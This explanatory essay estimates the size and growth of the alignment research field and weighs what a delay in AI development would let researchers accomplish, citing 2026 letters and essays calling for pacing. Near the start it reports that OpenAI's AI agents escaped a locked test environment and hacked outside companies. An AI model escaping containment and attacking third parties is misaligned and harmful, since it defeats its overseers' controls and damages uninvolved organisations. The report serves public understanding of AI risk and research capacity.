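# How fast alignment research has grown, and what it could do with an extra year

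## Why does the value of a delay depend on the size of the research field?

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. Some alignment researchers study how training shapes a model's behaviour. Others work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, or design tests for deception and cheating. Alignment research is one part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes evaluations of dangerous capabilities, security, governance and advocacy. Most counts measure the wider field. A headcount of AI safety is higher than one of alignment researchers because it includes people who do no alignment research, such as a lawyer who drafts a bill on AI audits.

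People also differ in how much of their time they spend on alignment. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time, or the same amount of time split among several people. For example, a professor who spends a quarter of her week on alignment and a doctoral student who spends three quarters of his together make one FTE. One FTE working for a year supplies one researcher-year, and twenty working for six months supply ten. The stock of effort is the total number of researcher-years spent on the problem so far.

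A delay means that highly capable AI arrives later than it otherwise would. A government might cause one by imposing a ban, a company by holding back a training run, or investors by losing interest. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, used a similarly broad definition that included a general slowdown, a shift of people and money from the riskier kinds of AI work to other kinds, and a halt to some kinds until strong confidence in their safety is possible.

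People who want a delay often argue that it would give alignment researchers more time. By that argument, a year of delay is worth what researchers would get done in it, which depends on how many researchers there are, how much each achieves, and how both figures change.

### The calls for time in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies (slightly more in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The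 signers feared that AI systems would soon do AI research themselves, and that capabilities would then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

The signers wanted society to have the option to "buy time". Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* pointed out that they did not ask for a pause. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI signers, wrote that going slower would give people "much-needed time to make it go well".

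In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that people use the time to advance alignment. The same month, a group of state lawmakers called on AI companies to pace development together and linked this to progress on alignment and safety, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

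On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a stop or a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down. By December, Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, the company wants to use the time for security and alignment and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with progress by January.

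Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He welcomed the essay but thought its timescale was far too short. His group believes that making the risk very small will take "many years of slowdown", even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI.

So one side speaks of a year or two and the other of many years. Part of that disagreement concerns how hard alignment is, and no headcount will settle it. The other part concerns how much work fits into a year, and there a headcount helps. A problem that needs 5,000 more researcher-years would take a field of 500 a decade and a field of 2,500 two years, if nothing but the amount of work mattered. (The numbers are invented. Nobody knows how many researcher-years alignment needs, and some research takes calendar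 time that extra people cannot shorten.)

### What has to happen in the added time

Spelled out, the argument that delay lowers risk through technical work has four steps:

1. Some measure makes highly capable AI arrive later than it otherwise would.
2. Researchers do alignment work in the added time.
3. The work produces results that would otherwise have come too late.
4. The companies that build the most capable systems use the results.

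The delay helps by this route only if every step holds. In its simplest form, the gain is then the number of researchers times each one's rate of progress times the added time.

A six-week pause may delay dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Anthropic postponed one pretraining run while continuing smaller-scale research. In the forecasting model used by Lifland's group, such a postponement delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate.

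In the model, a "waiting period" has a much larger effect. This rule would bar companies for a time from using a significantly more capable new AI model to improve later ones. Lifland assumed a wait of 60 to 90 days after every improvement, starting in January 2027. This delayed full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions, from one group's model. But even if the model understated the effect of the six-week postponement fivefold, the delay would still be far shorter than the pause.

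AI progress could also be delayed and still be faster than it is today. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects comments on the July letter, including one from the policy writer Dean Ball, who counts himself among the signers. Ball has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. That would be a delay if progress would otherwise have been even faster.

Without a delay, AI capabilities may well advance faster than before. WSOC-TV reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a research field of constant size would have half as many researcher-years between one level of capability and the next, so it would have to double in size to do as much work per step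 as before.

A delay helps only if there are researchers to use it, and Anthropic's postponement shows how much their number can matter. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to teams for safety, monitoring, safeguards and compliance, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News. If the whole alignment field has, as a round number, 1,000 full-time-equivalent researchers, a three-day delay gives it about eight extra researcher-years. A hundred engineers who switch to alignment supply between eleven and twelve in six weeks, or 100 if they stay for a year. This comparison overstates the benefit of the transfer, since newcomers need time to become useful and much of the work is security. Anthropic says it has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Even so, the postponement may well help alignment more by freeing people to work on it than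 by adding days.

The value of a delay also depends on how much each researcher can learn. Amodei thinks the early proposals for a pause, in 2023, made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares aligning them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, a researcher-year yields far more in 2026 than it did in 2023, and the number of researchers alone does not measure that difference.

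The worry is older than his essay. By 2022, Grace had heard the objection that safety work done far in advance might be nearly useless, so delay would do no harm but gain little. Another objection was that the best plan might be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work. Amodei's position in 2026 resembles that plan, which is convenient for him because his company spent the intervening years building the models. Early years also train researchers, even without good models to study. Someone who entered the field in 2023 and learned mostly from dead ends could be supervising others by 2026. If such people are scarce, a year of delay in 2023 might have been worthwhile for the researchers it trained, even if it produced few results.

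Amodei expects rival companies to adopt published safety methods, partly because good practice attracts staff and customers. He concedes that commercial competition also discourages this. A larger research field does not reduce that pressure, and a company in a hurry could ignore the sound methods the field produces.

### When research sets the length of the delay

Most of these proposals are about what researchers could do in a fixed period, but some would continue the delay until a particular result is achieved. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. More than 50,000 signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, along with strong public support. Anthropic's promise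 to extend its postponement if there isn't enough progress by January is a modest version of the same idea.

Under a rule of this kind, the size of the field affects how long the delay lasts. A small field would take longer to reach the consensus, and might never reach it if it lacked the necessary ideas. A longer wait would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Anyone who shares that hope, even in part, has reason to ask how much safety each year of waiting would bring, and whether more researchers could bring it sooner.

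### Benefits that do not pass through research

Extra time could lower risk even if alignment researchers did no work in it. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies may have to pace development so that society has time "to harden around these new capability levels" (quoted in Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Anthropic, in a statement to the same reporter, spoke of slowing AI "so society can prepare". In an extra year, legislators can pass laws, companies can repair vulnerable software, and governments can negotiate. Amodei adds that the public needs time to deliberate about how it wants people to use the technology.

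Advocates of delay tend to want all of this together. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July letter, wrote in a comment reproduced by thezvi that he would use slower development to pursue much better interpretability, a better science of how AI behaviour develops, stronger means of controlling AI systems and a large effort to automate alignment research. He also wanted independent auditors with plenty of practice, ways of governing superintelligence and better defences against biological threats. Amodei's September list is similarly mixed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises it as operational excellence at the companies, alignment, interpretability, and more time for testing models.

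The following sections measure only the value a delay would have through alignment research. Counts of alignment researchers cannot be used to estimate the value of an audit regime or a treaty. If an extra year yielded little research, that would weaken one argument for delay but leave the arguments from governance and preparation unaffected.

### Size, limits and growth

Discussions of the research channel often conflate how large the field is, what limits its growth, and whether a delay would change that growth.

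The size of the field determines what researchers could do with an extra year if it began tomorrow. Counting them is hard because job titles do not show who does alignment research or for how many hours a week. The field's size also helps us compare the extra year's work with what has already been done. If critical capabilities were a year away, one more year would double the time left, but it might add only modestly to the work researchers have done since about 2015.

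A research field may be small because funders will not pay for more people, because too few senior researchers can supervise newcomers, or because the people already in it have run out of promising problems to hand on. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a headcount cannot show which one applies. Economists would look for the binding constraint, the input whose increase would raise growth when more of the others would not. If a field is short of supervisors, for example, doubling the grants for trainees will mostly increase the number of trainees waiting for one.

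Whether a delay changes the field's growth depends on what drives that growth. If a shortage of supervisors limits it and newcomers need some years before they can supervise, a long delay could be worth more per year than a short one, because it would give them time to reach that point. If the field grows mainly because rapid AI progress alarms people and makes AI companies rich enough to hire them, a slowdown might remove part of what drives the growth. Researchers disagree about whether a pause would help or harm their work on balance.

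The field's size, its growth rate, and the effect of a slowdown on that growth are separate questions, and evidence about one doesn't settle another. A tiny field that doubles every two years will not stay tiny through a long delay, so its current size alone doesn't show that more time wouldn't help. Nor does its recent growth rate show how fast it would grow during a slowdown, because the slowdown could change that rate. For example, a field of 1,000 researchers that has been growing by 20% a year would have 1,200 after one added year if that growth continued, but still 1,000 if the slowdown stopped recruitment. After five added years, it would have about 2,500 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

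## How many people work on alignment, and how fast has the number grown?

The most quoted figures for the size of the field are 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as governance, policy and advocacy. Stephen McAleese made the count in September 2025 and gave the totals in a comment under *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*. Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so he listed organisations and estimated how many people at each one work on safety. Earlier counts relied on similar guesswork. These counts are good enough to show that the field has hundreds of technical researchers rather than tens of thousands, but they are a poor guide to how fast it has grown.

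### Counts up to 2023

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated in 2022 that about ten safety groups had about ten researchers each. That made about 100 people, up from about 30 in 2017. A 2018 tally listed 37 safety-focused researchers plus the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. A Vox article put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 50 in 2020.

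In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) collected several such figures, including Todd's and Vox's, and then made his own count. He listed 21 organisations and research groups doing technical work, and added a row for everyone else. Where he could, he used web pages that name an organisation's researchers. Otherwise he asked people who worked there, counted author names on publications and forum posts, or, as a last resort, used LinkedIn.

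He estimated that there were 277 technical researchers (range 99 to 558) and 86 non-technical ones (range 41 to 203). He got each range by adding up the low figures and the high figures for the individual organisations. The true number could be near either end only if he had guessed too high, or too low, for almost every organisation. That might happen if his definition of safety work was too loose or too strict, but ordinary mistakes about individual organisations would mostly cancel out.

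The largest row in his table was "Other", with 80 people. These were independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes who wrote on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and belonged to none of the listed organisations. In an earlier version he had counted some authors twice, once on the forum and once at their employer. After a reader pointed this out, he went through about six months of authors by hand.

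*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, January 2023) raised 80,000 Hours' estimate from 300 full-time equivalents to 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. Hilton left out people still training for such work, and engineers whose systems were useful for safety research but had another main purpose.

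Hilton combined three estimates of the number of technical FTEs. One used AI Watch, Issa Rice's database of people and organisations associated with AI safety, and gave a mean of 196. Another adapted McAleese's count and gave 267. A third adapted an estimate by Gavin Leech, which included a share of academic computer science, and gave 580. Hilton took the geometric mean (the cube root of their product), which is lower than the ordinary average, and got about 310.

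The third estimate is more than twice as high as either of the others, probably in large part because of how it treats universities. Hilton's total almost exactly matches McAleese's for 2022, but McAleese's count was one of Hilton's three inputs, so the match is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent estimates would be.

Hilton described the rise in 80,000 Hours' published figure from 300 to 400 as an improvement in the estimate, so it does not show that the field grew by a third. He had spent three or four hours on the old estimate and about two days on the new one. He also guessed that another 800 people worked in complementary roles, but the interval for that calculation ran from 2 to 2,357.

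AI Watch records when people started, but it isn't clearly a better source for growth. Recorded starts rose from 359 in 2015 to 931 in 2021, then dropped to 534 in 2023. The drop probably has more to do with data entry than with the field, as Rice last updated the site in June 2024 and the project was short of money. The database also lists 363 people at OpenAI, apparently the company's staff in general. About nine in ten of its 9,061 positions have no label showing how they relate to AI safety.

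### How McAleese made the 2025 count

McAleese's update of 2025 is the basis for most current statements about growth. For technical work he proceeded as follows:

1. He searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and visited their websites. His list had 70 entries, each with a founding year and, for a few, a year of closure.
2. He estimated the FTEs at each one from its team page, LinkedIn and its research output. The final number was a judgement, not a tally of names.
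3. For every year from 2010 to 2025 he added up the staff of all the organisations that existed in that year.
4. He fitted an exponential curve to these totals, that is, he looked for the constant percentage growth that came closest to them.

The curve for organisations rises by 24% a year, which doubles it in about 3.2 years. The curve for FTEs rises by 21% a year and doubles in about 3.6 years. Both doubling times are calculated as ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), where *g* is the annual growth rate as a fraction.

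McAleese's first published total for 2025 was 620 technical FTEs. It had two entries for Apart Research, one with 10 FTEs and one with 40. Apart organises research events and projects for newcomers, and a reader asked whether the second entry stood for volunteers. McAleese replied that it was a mistake. The version on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, has 604. The duplicate hardly matters for the total, but the difference between 10 and 40 shows how much room his method leaves for judgement.

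The third step creates a more serious problem for the growth rate. McAleese had staff estimates only for 2025, so he used each organisation's 2025 figure for every year since its founding. He estimated that Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, had 30 safety researchers in 2025, so his series also has 30 there in 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 people then, while the series had about 50. In reply, McAleese confirmed that he had used this method and agreed that his figure was too high.

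The 2018 entries in his table add up to about 134 technical FTEs. The 2018 tally had 37 people plus MIRI, which is less than half of 134 even with a generous allowance for MIRI's staff. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, since the later table includes 20 FTEs at the Stanford Center for AI Safety and 15 in David Krueger's research group, which he built up over many years. But most of the gap seems to come from the method.

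If the early totals are too high, true growth was faster than 21% a year. The method also misses hiring at existing organisations, because the totals only rise when somebody founds a new one. If Anthropic doubles its alignment staff, the new people appear in every year back to 2021 and the slope barely changes. This may explain why one reader thought the last points of the series looked like the top of an S-curve. McAleese answered that the year was not over and that he could not yet have found all the organisations of 2025. That is reasonable, but the method also contributes, because his list has only five organisations that started in 2025, with 24 FTEs between them, and growth at the older ones could not show up.

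### A better estimate of growth

In 2022 McAleese had instead assumed that each organisation grew in a straight line from zero at its founding to its current size, so that DeepMind had half of its present safety staff halfway through its history. This implied that the number of technical researchers had grown by 28% a year since 2000. Both growth histories are assumed rather than observed. The straight line is closer to how organisations behave, though McAleese noted that it fits badly where a group grows fast and then levels off.

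The older model projected 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% fewer than the 604 he found. So either growth sped up, or his second count was more complete.

A simpler approach is to compare two counts that the same person made at different times. Todd's figures of 30 in 2017 and 100 in 2022 imply growth of 27% a year, and McAleese's 277 in 2022 and 604 in 2025 imply 30%. But McAleese's two lists cover different groups. About twenty groups on the later list, with roughly 140 FTEs, existed in 2022 but had no row of their own in the earlier table. The later list also has no row for "Other", so it leaves out most independent researchers. Removing the 80 people in "Other" from the 2022 total and adding those 140 raises it to about 340 and lowers growth to 21% a year. That is probably too low, since it assumes that the twenty groups were as large in 2022 as in 2025.

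| Basis of the estimate | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's curve of 2025 | 2010–2025 | 21% | 3.6 years | Organisations have their 2025 staff from the start |
| McAleese's curve of 2022 | 2000–2022 | 28% | 2.8 years | Staff grow in a straight line from zero |
| Todd: 30 to 100 | 2017–2022 | 27% | 2.9 years | Very round numbers |
| McAleese: 277 to 604 | 2022–2025 | 30% | 2.7 years | The later list is more complete |
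| The same, with matching coverage | 2022–2025 | 21% | 3.6 years | Groups missed in 2022 have their 2025 staff |
| 2018 tally (about 50 with MIRI) to 604 | 2018–2025 | 43% | 1.9 years | A narrow count against a broad one |

The number of technical researchers has therefore probably grown by 20% to 30% a year, doubling about every three years. The last row compares counts that use different definitions. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports even faster growth of 3000% between 2017 and 2025, from a few dozen people to over a thousand, or about 54% a year. The article draws on Todd for 2017 and McAleese for 2025. If the 2017 number is Todd's 30 or so researchers, the article is comparing a small core of researchers with a total in which nearly half the people work on policy, governance and advocacy.

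The difference between 20% and 30% annual growth matters more over time. Starting from 604 technical FTEs in September 2025, the field would have between 730 and 790 a year later. It would reach 1,000 in the late summer of 2027 at 30% growth, or in the spring or summer of 2028 at 20%. McAleese expected roughly this growth when he made his first count in 2022, with the field less than half as large.

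McAleese's two counts are no basis for estimating growth in non-technical work. He counted 86 people in 2022 and about 500 in 2025, which would mean growth of around 80% a year. Some of that growth was real, since the European AI Office, with 50 FTEs on his list, did not exist in 2022. But he also drew the boundary much more widely in 2025. For 2022, he first estimated ten people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that also studies ethics and the humanities, then lowered this to four after a reader objected. His 2025 estimate for the institute was 25. When someone who works there told him that perhaps a quarter of that was relevant to advanced AI, he offered to lower the estimate again.

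### Who is missing from the count

The most thorough objection to the 2025 figures came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. He thought McAleese had counted people who work at organisations with an AI safety label, who are considerably fewer than the people who work on AI safety. Some academics spend nearly all their time on it without using the term. The figures also include people at safety organisations who don't work on safety, but he expected this overcount to be smaller than the undercount.

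McAleese accepted this. His total leaves out people who think of themselves as language-model researchers and divide their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. In 2024 he had already written under *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety* that he suspected academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations. If he is right, his series understates the field's growth as well as its size.

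Even labelled groups can be hard to count. The same critic estimated that his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs. McAleese's estimates for it were 25 in 2022 and 10 in 2025, which would mean it had lost more than half its researchers. The critic also found that McAleese's count left out many Chinese groups, including some that call themselves AI safety groups. The technical list has one research group in China, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs.

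Another reader tried to estimate the undercount from the revisions. McAleese's estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 rose from fewer than 50 in his 2022 model to more than 100 in his 2025 model. The reader argued that if he keeps discovering people who have been in the field for years, he is probably missing many now, and the true figure could be 50 to 100% higher. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, but that switching from a straight line to constant staff had also raised the early totals. This weakens the argument considerably, because the new method includes all 30 of DeepMind's 2025 researchers in the 2016 total, which raises it without any new people being discovered. An undercount is still likely, but we can't tell from the revisions how large it is.

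Several entries on the technical list fall outside alignment research in the narrow sense. Evaluations account for 100 FTEs, half of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, and AI security and forecasting account for about 25 more. Without these the list has a little under 500, although some evaluators test models for deception, which could count as alignment research. Others on the list run training programmes or shared offices, which helps alignment researchers but isn't research. The list leaves out most trainees, though programmes expect to train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026.

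### Partial counts from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the full count in 2026. In February, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* suggested that 1,100 was an undercount, for the reason the Berkeley critic had given, and that "a few thousand people" were focused on the most important risks from advanced AI. The article gives no method for that estimate. The estimate includes people who work on bioweapons, concentration of power and conflict as well as alignment, so the alignment field could still be well under a thousand people.

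In March, Olson (2026) reported a more detailed count, covering only the companies, in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had declined to say how many people they employed on safety, so the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages. Among the companies' more than 11,000 employees, it identified 373 who worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, including 119 at Anthropic.

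Six months earlier, McAleese had estimated 85 technical FTEs at the same companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and no entry for xAI. Readers had already told him that this looked low, and one thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. He said he had tried to count teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and had judged their size partly from what they published. This method would miss staff who do safety work only some of the time or who don't publish.

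Hiring explains at most a small part of the difference between 85 and 373. Mint's text of the column describes a very wide search that included security staff, people who try to prevent chatbots from harming users' mental health, temporary fellows, and outsiders who hunt for bugs for rewards. Many of them do no alignment research. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic nevertheless called the estimate too low, while xAI did not reply to the columnist's questions. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, because safety work is part of all its main teams. None of the companies gave its own figure. A company that wants to look responsible has reason to prefer a high number, but a search of job titles will also miss an engineer who builds safety tests under the title "member of technical staff". Glass.ai tried to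 include such people but almost certainly missed some.

Replacing McAleese's 85 with Glass.ai's 373 and keeping the rest of his list raises the technical total from about 600 to about 900. As a count of alignment researchers, that total includes too many people at the companies and too few at universities and in China. A round figure of 1,000 FTEs for late 2026 is plausible if it includes academics McAleese missed, but it would be about 25% too high on his narrower basis.

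A single company can now change these numbers noticeably. At 20 to 30% annual growth, the whole field adds 120 to 180 technical FTEs a year. Anthropic is moving about as many engineers, well over 100, to safety and related teams, though perhaps only a fraction of them will do alignment research. Growth may not be as smooth as in the past, because a company can make transfers like this within weeks and reverse them as quickly.

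### Compared with capabilities research

The number of people who make AI systems more capable has probably grown faster. One reader of McAleese's 2025 count estimated that growth at 30 to 40% a year, based on OpenAI growing from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, Anthropic and DeepMind more than tripling, new companies entering, and the number of machine-learning papers roughly doubling every two years.

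These figures do not agree very well. OpenAI's staff has grown by almost 80% a year, but that includes salespeople and lawyers as well as safety researchers. The number of papers has doubled every two years, or grown 41% a year, but it can rise because each author writes more, and many of the papers have no influence on the most capable models. The reader's 30 to 40% is lower than either rate. Some discount is reasonable for these reasons, but its size is a guess. 80,000 Hours also says that the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in funding and staff, but gives no rate.

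The ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers is even less certain than the growth of the two groups, because it depends on who counts as a capabilities researcher. In 2022, Todd estimated that there were more than 100,000, or a thousand for every safety researcher. McAleese thought that was far too high and would have counted only people who advance the state of the art. Glass.ai's figures give about 30 employees for every safety worker at the four companies, but they include all staff, even accountants and recruiters, and define safety work very broadly.

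A better comparison would need yearly counts of technical staff at the leading companies, broken down by type of work. The companies have this information but would not release it, so Olson had to commission an estimate. Her estimate covers a single point in 2026, so it can't show how fast the number has grown.

Most of the apparent gap in growth rates could come from McAleese's method. If the number of technical safety researchers grows by 21% a year, as he estimates, and the number of capabilities researchers grows by 35%, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers will rise by more than 70% in five years. With 40% growth in capabilities researchers, the ratio will double in less than five years. But if the number of safety researchers grows by close to 30% a year and the number of capabilities researchers grows at the bottom of the reader's range, the ratio will hardly change. The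 available counts are compatible with both a doubling and almost no change.

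## How much research does the field produce?

Counts of the AI safety papers published in 2023 include 101, 160, 890 and about 14,000, depending on the definition and the sources searched. The lowest count comes from three conferences and covers work on highly capable AI systems. The highest comes from a general database of academic publishing and includes research on fairness and on data poisoning (attacks that corrupt the data a model learns from). Output has grown by about a third a year under the broad definition and has roughly doubled every year under the narrow one.

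### Broad counts

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University makes the largest count. It includes papers on anything that people commonly link to AI safety, security and related concerns. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, its staff wrote rules for recognising such papers, many based on keywords, and kept a rule only if at least 74% of the papers it picked out belonged in the count. They used these rules to label a larger set of papers, trained a classifier on the labels, and ran it on every English-language AI article in ETO's database. The classifier makes mistakes, so ETO presents its numbers as estimates.

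ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Yearly output rose by 315% over the first period and 312% over the second, or 33% a year in both. Safety stayed at about 2% of AI research because the rest of AI research grew too. If growth were a steady 33% a year, about 14,000 of the 45,000 articles would date from 2023. The true number may be higher, since ETO saw an especially big jump that year.

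ETO moved the window to 2019–2024 in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The new data page, *AI safety*, lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. ETO also says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly a tenth of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Safety would be just under 3% of those.

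American output grew by 66% over those five years, or 11% a year, against 365% for China and 1,481% for India. China started from a low level. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that safety made up 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1% of Chinese ones. But the national figures are unreliable. In the previous edition, American organisations had 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, which is more than in the new edition, even though the new one covers a later period. ETO revised its data on authors' affiliations between the two editions, which probably explains the drop.

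Evidence on the years before 2017 is thin. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, found that publications increased from 2016 and attributed this partly to the spread of deep learning. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covered robustness, interpretability and reward learning (methods by which a system learns what to aim for). According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, research in the first two areas began growing quickly around 2017. Reward learning grew more slowly, and some of its papers were about robotics unrelated to deep learning.

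### Narrow counts

Riedel and Deibel used the strictest definition in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. They included a paper only if it was motivated by concern about transformative AI (systems powerful enough to change society profoundly) and contributed something substantial on safety. They excluded papers that researchers would probably have written anyway, however relevant. To find papers, they asked organisations for lists and searched existing reviews. They aimed for complete coverage only of formal papers from 17 safety-focused organisations between 2016 and 2020, which came to about 360 items, including work on governance and strategy.

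These organisations produced 73 technical papers in 2019 and 50 in 2020. With papers from everyone else included, the totals were 92 and 82. Blog posts rose from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall in papers. New papers take time to reach a database like theirs, but papers on governance and strategy from the same year showed no similar drop. Riedel and Deibel cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data.

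Judging the motives behind research takes people who know the field, and reviewing thousands of papers a year would take them a lot of time. Recent counts instead use a language model to classify papers from their titles and abstracts. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a LessWrong post, covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to 2026. The model sorted them into frontier AI safety, reliability, ethics, and general capabilities.

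*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) did much the same for 69,290 papers from ten conferences, to test whether safety research addresses racial harm. It defined safety as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. It put fairness and privacy in an ethics class, and the robustness of narrower models in a reliability class. For 98% of papers, a second language model agreed with the first on whether the paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, but the two agreed less well on whether that concern was central.

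*A genealogy of AI safety* instead ran one combined keyword search on arXiv, the preprint server where most AI papers first appear, and counted each paper once.

| Year | Three conferences (*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*) | Ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) | Preprints (*A genealogy of AI safety*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) | – |
| 2021 | 31 (0.7%) | – | 351 |
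| 2022 | 48 (1.0%) | – | 427 |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) | 890 |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 3,813 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 (8.3%) | – | – |

The percentages are shares of all accepted papers. Safety papers grew by 96% a year at the three conferences and by 107% a year at the ten between 2020 and 2025. The two series agree closely, but they are hardly independent because they share the three largest sources of safety papers, use very similar classes and rely on models from the same company. The preprints grew by 82% a year from 2021 to 2025.

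The keyword search of preprints probably overcounts safety papers. It found more than 7,600 for 2021 to 2025 alone. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 known safety papers and collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, judged about 3,000 of these to be safety papers. This citation method undercounts because it misses papers that cite little of the established literature.

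The yearly reviews by Gavin Leech and colleagues are selective guides to research agendas, so they give no growth rate. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and said they were not specialists in most of the topics. The review's website lists 34 papers on testing models for particular capabilities and six on testing them for dangerous knowledge about weapons.

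### Why the growth rates differ

Silva and Oduro's data show how much the definition alone changes the growth rate. The ethics papers in their dataset, most of them on fairness and privacy, rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, or 31% a year, close to ETO's 33%. Safety and ethics together rose from 352 to 2,495, or 48% a year, less than half the rate for safety alone. A broad count combines a small, very fast-growing topic with larger ones growing about as fast as AI research in general, or a little faster.

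The growth rate also depends on the period measured. The number of narrow safety papers at the ten conferences grew by 68% a year up to 2023 and by 183% a year over the next two years. ETO's worldwide growth figures end in 2023, so they don't cover the period of fastest growth.

People who agree to exclude ethics can still disagree about what counts as safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. They kept 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. Their own classifier labeled 27% of these as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. Some of the general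 machine learning papers used safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning.

The share also depends on the comparison group. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared safety and reliability papers only with other research on generative AI, from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability papers made up 14% of the total at universities (438 of 3,140) and 20% at AI companies (255 of 1,272). These shares are several times ETO's 2%, mainly because ETO's figure is a share of all AI research, most of which has nothing to do with chatbots or image generators.

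### Output per researcher

Dividing papers by researchers greatly overstates the growth in output per person, because most of the papers come from people McAleese did not count. He counted 277 technical safety researchers in 2022 and 604 in 2025. With 48 and 744 papers at the three conferences in those years, output per researcher would have risen from 0.17 to 1.2, a sevenfold increase in three years.

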